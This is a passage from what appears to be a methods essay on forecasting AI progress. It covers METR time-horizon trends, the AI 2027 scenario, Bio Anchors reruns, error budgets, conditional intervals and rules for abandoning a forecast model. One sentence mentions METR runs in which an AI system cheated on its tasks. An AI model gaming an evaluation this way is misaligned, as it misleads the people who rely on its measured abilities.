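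Another test comes at the end of 2026. By then, a central path from the original model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, while a path with the same timeline in the newer AI Futures Model reaches about a year. With 40-hour weeks and a 2,000-hour year, those figures differ by a factor of 17, or four doublings. A measured horizon of 120 hours would match the original model's path and fall far short of the newer model's, but METR's January suite has no tasks long enough to measure a horizon of that length.

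### Grading by outsiders

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be generous, especially when the predictions are qualitative. The AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions on pace, although it found that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, while its scenario had them three to nine months apart. It accepted the prediction that companies would update their AI systems "frequently". A reader objected in the comments that nobody had defined the word, and said they had expected something closer to daily or weekly retraining.

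Outside review can also expose problems with a measure. In comments on a review in the newsletter Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author explained why the scenario had scored badly on uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. Nobody can observe uplift directly, and the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. That revision caused most of the low score, so the score is a poor measure of how fast uplift has grown since then.

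An earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, written in 2021, can be checked against more years of events. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from it about the years that followed.

| Year predicted | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of correct predictions falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected if errors grow with lead time. However, there are few predictions, and the grader alone decided what counted as ambiguous. It is also hard to judge the total of 19 correct predictions out of 35 without a baseline, because some may have been easy. *AI 2027* included one correct prediction that was already true when it was published, as its authors acknowledge.

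Some prominent predictions for 2025 greatly overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Victor Taelin's prediction of human-level AI by the end of the year as false, and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning system would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. This did not happen, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. Musk's prediction can't be scored this way without guessing what probability he meant by "probably".

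### Errors differ by measure

Published forecasts of AI have been too low in some cases and too high in others. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave too little probability to all four AI outcomes. The survey respondents' forecasts for 2025 were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. *AI 2027* was too fast overall but slightly too low on OpenAI's revenue, which it predicted would be $18 billion and which reached about $20 billion. The survey, *AI 2027* and the high forecast of Pimpale and colleagues were all too high on SWE-bench Verified.

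These results don't show that forecasters learned from their mistakes between 2022 and 2025, because the tournament and the survey had different participants. The tournament included generalists and experts on many subjects, while the survey attracted readers of an AI newsletter. The questions also had different lead times, up to about three years in the tournament and about one year in the survey. A forecaster who wants to correct for past errors should therefore do so separately for each measure and lead time, rather than add a general allowance for surprise in one direction.

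### Wrong inputs or a wrong response

An input-driven forecast can be wrong because the inputs differed from those it assumed or because capability responded to them differently than it predicted. Climate scientists have a way to separate the two. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) examined warming projections from models published between 1970 and 2007. Those models need assumptions about future emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. Hausfather and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Simply put* (2023), that nobody can expect climate modellers to forecast these accurately.

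They therefore compared each model with observations in two ways. One comparison used the change in temperature over time, which includes errors in both the inputs and the physics. The other used the ratio

response = change in temperature / change in forcing

Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. A climate model run with too much carbon dioxide would project too much warming by 2020, but its ratio of warming to forcing could still be right. This ratio is a useful test because temperature responds almost linearly to forcing. Hausfather and colleagues report that most of the models matched the observed warming, particularly after accounting for errors in the forcings. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* plots a selection of these projections both over time and against forcing.

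For AI, a reviewer can rerun the old model, unchanged, with the inputs that actually occurred:

actual − forecast = ( rerun − forecast ) + ( actual − rerun )

Rerunning a forecast with the actual inputs separates two parts of its error. The rerun minus the original forecast is the input error. The actual outcome minus the rerun is the error in the modelled response to those inputs, together with any measurement error and chance events. Suppose a forecaster used the equation of Ho and colleagues and assumed that training compute would quadruple every year, which gives a forecast gain of 1.60 units of capability over three years. If compute only doubled each year and capability rose by 1.00 unit, the rerun gives 1.25. The input error is then −0.35 units and the rest is −0.25. Without the rerun, the forecaster might reduce the estimated effect of compute too much. The two errors could also have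 opposite signs and offset each other, so a forecast could be accurate despite both.

The best AI example is Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated when developers could afford enough effective compute to train human-level AI. Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 to include AI's help with research, and his median date was 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox later compared both models' inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute, but they had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's estimate was 200%. When Crox put Epoch's inputs into Davidson's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

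Cotra's low figure came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. That equals a gain of 68% a year, which Cotra reduced further because she expected slower progress on human-level AI than on a narrow task. She also wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that a better estimate would have corrected the forecast, because social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date looked reasonable. Nobody can test this, but it is a reason to choose inputs before looking at the date they produce.

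The rerun corrects only the inputs. It can't show whether Cotra and Davidson were right about how much effective compute human-level AI requires, because nobody has built human-level AI, so 2030 is still a forecast. The inputs are also harder to measure than in climate science. Climate scientists can estimate forcing independently of the temperature record, but AI researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from how fast capability has grown relative to compute. Feeding that estimate back into a model makes the model's response to its inputs look more accurate than it is. A stricter test would treat only physical compute as an input and count errors in algorithmic progress as errors in the model's response.

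A few other forecasts include enough detail to allow such a split. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch's GATE model turn compute and research into progress, and both can be rerun with new inputs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats investment, compute, data, hardware and energy separately, so reviewers will be able to compare each with what happened. Whitfill and colleagues stated the compute path behind their slowdown forecast, and the forecast will become informative if compute growth slows around 2028, as they assumed.

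The error in *AI 2027* can be partly split between its forecast of inputs, such as compute, and its assumptions about how capabilities respond to them. The AI Futures Project found that compute was mostly on schedule while SWE-bench Verified scores lagged, which suggests the error is in the assumed response. But companies disclose little about their training runs, and the project is very uncertain about the largest ones. The errors in METR's trend line and the survey medians can't be split this way because those forecasts don't include a path for compute or research.

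## Combining and reporting the errors

A planner can't do much with a list of separate errors. The forecaster has to convert them to a common unit, work out which ones overlap, and combine the rest.

### An error budget for the end of 2027

The line through the five AI systems from 2025 gives a 50% time horizon of 529 hours on 31 December 2027. The table lists the errors in that forecast, measured in doublings.

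| Source of error | Size | Relation to the line's own interval |
|---|---|---|
| The line's own 95% interval | ±4.4 | |
| Choice of tasks | ±1 | Mostly separate, so it can be added |
| Choice of window (adding GPT-4) | 1.8 lower | Overlaps, because the interval already allows for slower growth |
| Bounded-error range (δ = 0.5) | −3.2 to +2.2 | Alternative |
| Scatter read as process noise | ±13.7 | Alternative |

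The sum of all five rows, about 24 doublings or a factor of 18 million, is meaningless because the regression interval, the bounded-error range and the process-noise interval are three interpretations of the same five measurements. A forecaster has to choose one of these three or report them separately.

Smaller corrections can overlap too. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's correction for noisy human times lowers the horizon by 0.65 doublings on its own, and METR's shared slope lowers it by 0.52. Together they lower it by only 0.61 doublings, about half their sum.

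### Independent and shared errors

If two errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of their sum = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρ × s₁ × s₂

For independent errors ρ is zero, so the squares add. Interval widths combine in roughly the same way if they have the same coverage. Adding task choice to the line's interval gives

√(4.4² + 1²) = 4.5 doublings

Accounting for task choice widens the 95% interval from 25–11,000 hours to about 24–12,000, so a better sample of tasks would hardly improve this forecast. Task choice matters more when the fit includes GPT-4, widening the interval from 1.6 to 1.9 doublings.

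For errors with a single cause, ρ is 1 and the standard deviations add directly. If a forecaster's growth rate is off by 0.5 doublings a year, the error reaches 1.5 doublings after three years. Three independent yearly errors of that size would typically total only √3 × 0.5, or 0.87 doublings. Treating a wrong growth rate as a series of independent shocks therefore makes the three-year interval little more than half as wide as it should be.

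### Spread within and between models

Rival models need different treatment, because at most one of them is right. The forecaster can show their projections side by side or mix them with stated weights. For a mixture, the law of total variance separates the uncertainty inside each model from the disagreement between them:

total variance = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ² + Σ wᵢ × (mᵢ − m)²

Here wᵢ is a model's weight, mᵢ its central forecast, sᵢ its standard deviation, and m the weighted average of the central forecasts. For example, the two models could be the straight lines with and without GPT-4, each with a weight of one half. Their standard deviations at the end of 2027 are 0.84 and 2.39 doublings, and their central forecasts are each 0.88 doublings from m.

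- Within models: ½ × 0.84² + ½ × 2.39² = 3.2
- Between models: 0.88² = 0.8

The total is 4.0, a standard deviation of 2 doublings, and disagreement between the models accounts for about a fifth of the variance.

The shape of the curve matters far more than the window. Lifland's prior weights, after updating on the five systems, become 14% for the slowing curve, 49% for the straight line and 37% for the accelerating curve. With these weights, the variance between the three curves' central forecasts is 13.8. Swapping the prior weights of the slowing and accelerating curves cuts it to 5.0, so most of this variance reflects the forecaster's prior.

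Lifland's weights also give an average of about 2,700 hours, which none of the three curves predicts. When predictions differ this much, showing them side by side is more useful than giving a single average.

### One interval for each path

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how capability would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. An unconditional forecast of a 20% chance doesn't help decision-makers who want to know whether their actions would change that chance. A conditional projection gives one interval for each specified set of choices, and the forecaster states the probability of each set separately.

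The next table does this for the five-system line. It uses Whitfill and colleagues' rule that halving compute growth halves horizon growth, and ignores the delay before a change in compute affects finished AI systems. A working month is 167 hours.

| Path for 2027 | Central forecast | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows as before | 529 hours | 25–11,000 hours | 84% |
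| Compute growth halves from January | 181 hours | 15–2,200 hours | 54% |
| No frontier training all year | 62 hours | 9–430 hours | 10% |

The slower paths have narrower intervals because an error in the growth rate has less growth to act on.

A forecaster who gives the three paths probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gets an overall chance of 68% that the horizon will exceed a working month. With 30%, 40% and 30%, the chance is 50%. If the forecaster published only the 68%, readers who expected a slowdown couldn't adjust it to their own probabilities. A government considering a pause needs the separate rows, since its own decision determines which path applies.

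Readers can easily miss a condition that a forecast depends on. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* clarified that the AI Futures Project's dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. The project admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates were adjusted for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

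A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can differ greatly from one that allows for it. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, assuming no such slowdown. A reader who thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, and would reduce the chance to 20%, would get an overall figure of 50%.

### How far ahead an interval is useful

An interval is no longer useful for a decision once it is wider than the decision's error tolerance. The table shows how long each model's 95% interval stays within each of two tolerances, counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

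| Tolerable error | Five systems, fixed line | Same plus GPT-4, fixed line | Five systems, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 (2 doublings) | 7 months | 3.1 years | 52 days |
| Factor of 8 (3 doublings) | 15 months | 5.6 years | 102 days |

A planner who can tolerate a factor-of-4 error could use the five-system forecast only until June 2026. The 5.6-year figure is not credible, because it assumes a constant growth rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates a 170-day doubling time four years ahead, to one-month tasks at 80% reliability, but its author has little confidence in extrapolating that far. Compute growth will probably start to slow near the end of that period, and horizon growth could also become much faster than exponential.

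Some decisions can be made even when the interval is wide. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if AI systems reached a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 and it had not prepared. If preparing costs $3 million and prevents the whole loss, the company should prepare when the probability of reaching that horizon is above 30%. The five-system line gives 84% and the line with GPT-4 gives 44%, so it should prepare on either forecast. If preparing costs $6 million, the break-even probability is 60%, and the decision depends on the choice of window.

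### When to drop a model

A forecaster should decide in advance what result would make them drop the model, because a miss is easy to explain away afterwards. One outcome outside a 95% interval is not enough, since a correct model has about a 40% chance of at least one such miss over ten independent outcomes.

A better rule compares the model with a named rival model. Before each release, the forecaster records the probability each model gives to every possible result. After the release, they divide the rival's probability for the actual result by the model's, and multiply this ratio by the ratios from earlier releases. They drop the model if the product reaches 20. If the model is right, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however many releases they check.

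The result for Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the five-system line over the line with GPT-4 by about 3 to 1. Two more results of the same strength would bring the combined ratio to about 27 to 1, and the forecaster would drop the line with GPT-4. The rule also has to specify the task suite, the list of AI systems and how to treat runs in which a system cheated, since METR has published three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

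Public forecasts rarely include such precise rules. When asked what evidence would change its forecast, the AI Futures Project said it would expect much shorter timelines if METR's trend were "very obviously" growing faster than exponentially, but it gave no threshold. Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting long-timeline scenarios when AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, but applying this threshold still requires defining "substantially" and measuring the share.

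### Simple trends and expert judgement

A main author of METR's original paper supports using a simple trend with frank caveats. This author doesn't claim to know any single system's horizon precisely, but stands by the long-run slope and the straight-line date of 2030 for a one-month horizon. More elaborate models don't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. According to METR's note, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling gets, can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

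Simple models have also been good at predicting data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four capability measures and compared their predictions of held-out data. A pair of separate straight lines predicted best on three of the four measures. That favours a single change of pace over continuous acceleration, although it doesn't rule out another change.

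The case for using judgement is stronger where there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation is often better at predicting progress on tasks AI systems can already do a little, but argues that it fails for tasks they cannot do at all. For example, a 2016 table of important AI capabilities listed neither programming nor mathematics.

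Erdil instead reasons from the human brain. He assumes that the computation needed to find algorithms as good as the brain's is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the amount already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of roughly 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution, which nobody can test, but he states it explicitly, so readers can substitute their own.

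Forecasters can also use judgement to correct a formal interval that leaves something out. A critic of the AI Futures Project advised making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty instead of relying on the project's model. The project replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". The two positions are compatible, since a planner can use a model and still prepare for it to be wrong.

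The direction of a judgemental correction is hard to get right, though. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes made his August date later, but by November he had moved his median for full automation of AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Such an allowance should usually widen the interval in both directions, unless the forecaster has a reason to expect errors on one side.

### A checklist for other people's projections

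| Check | Question for the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Data version | Which release of which measurement did you use, and can others get it? |
| Omitted errors | What does the interval leave out, and how large could it be? |
| Rivals tried | Which other models did you fit, and what did each one give? |
| Hindcast record | How has the method done on outcomes it had not seen? |
| Conditions | What has to stay true for the forecast to apply? |
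| Rule for revision | What observation would make you drop the model? |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) provides a good test. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the forecast more than anything else, but outsiders can't check most of its important evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted also had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra wants far more and better evidence.

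METR's headline estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times, but the result is sensitive to the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included all developers. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the headline estimate implies that AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is the value Lifland and colleagues use. Starting from 1.4 instead gives about 1.3.

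**Omitted errors.** Benchmark progress may not carry over to real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with company data on everyday work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, a gap of at least five doublings. Part of the gap arises because experts finish tasks up to 10 times faster than the people in METR's timing data. The November forecast relies less on time horizons than earlier ones, but it still depends on benchmark scores and on employees' estimates of their own productivity. According to the forecast, those estimates may be too optimistic.

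The update does well to try rival methods, reporting several simple extrapolations alongside the project's full model, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But many of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date greatly.

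The project's August model did badly on its first big test. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues disclose this and look for the cause, but reach no strong conclusions. They keep the model but use only the simulated paths that match METR's estimate. Those paths come from the edge of the old distribution, so if the model has the wrong form, the selection may only have picked parameter values that mask the error.

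The forecast explicitly assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but readers could disagree about whether OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count as substantial. The update also calls for an industry-wide pause, which would make the forecast impossible to score.

A reader can construct a rule for revision from the update's figures. One of its calculations assumes that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, so the excess over 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. If the excess grows 3.5-fold again in the next six months, the speed-up will be about 3.5 times by May 2027. A comparable measurement of 1.7 or less at that point would be a good reason to drop the fastest models.
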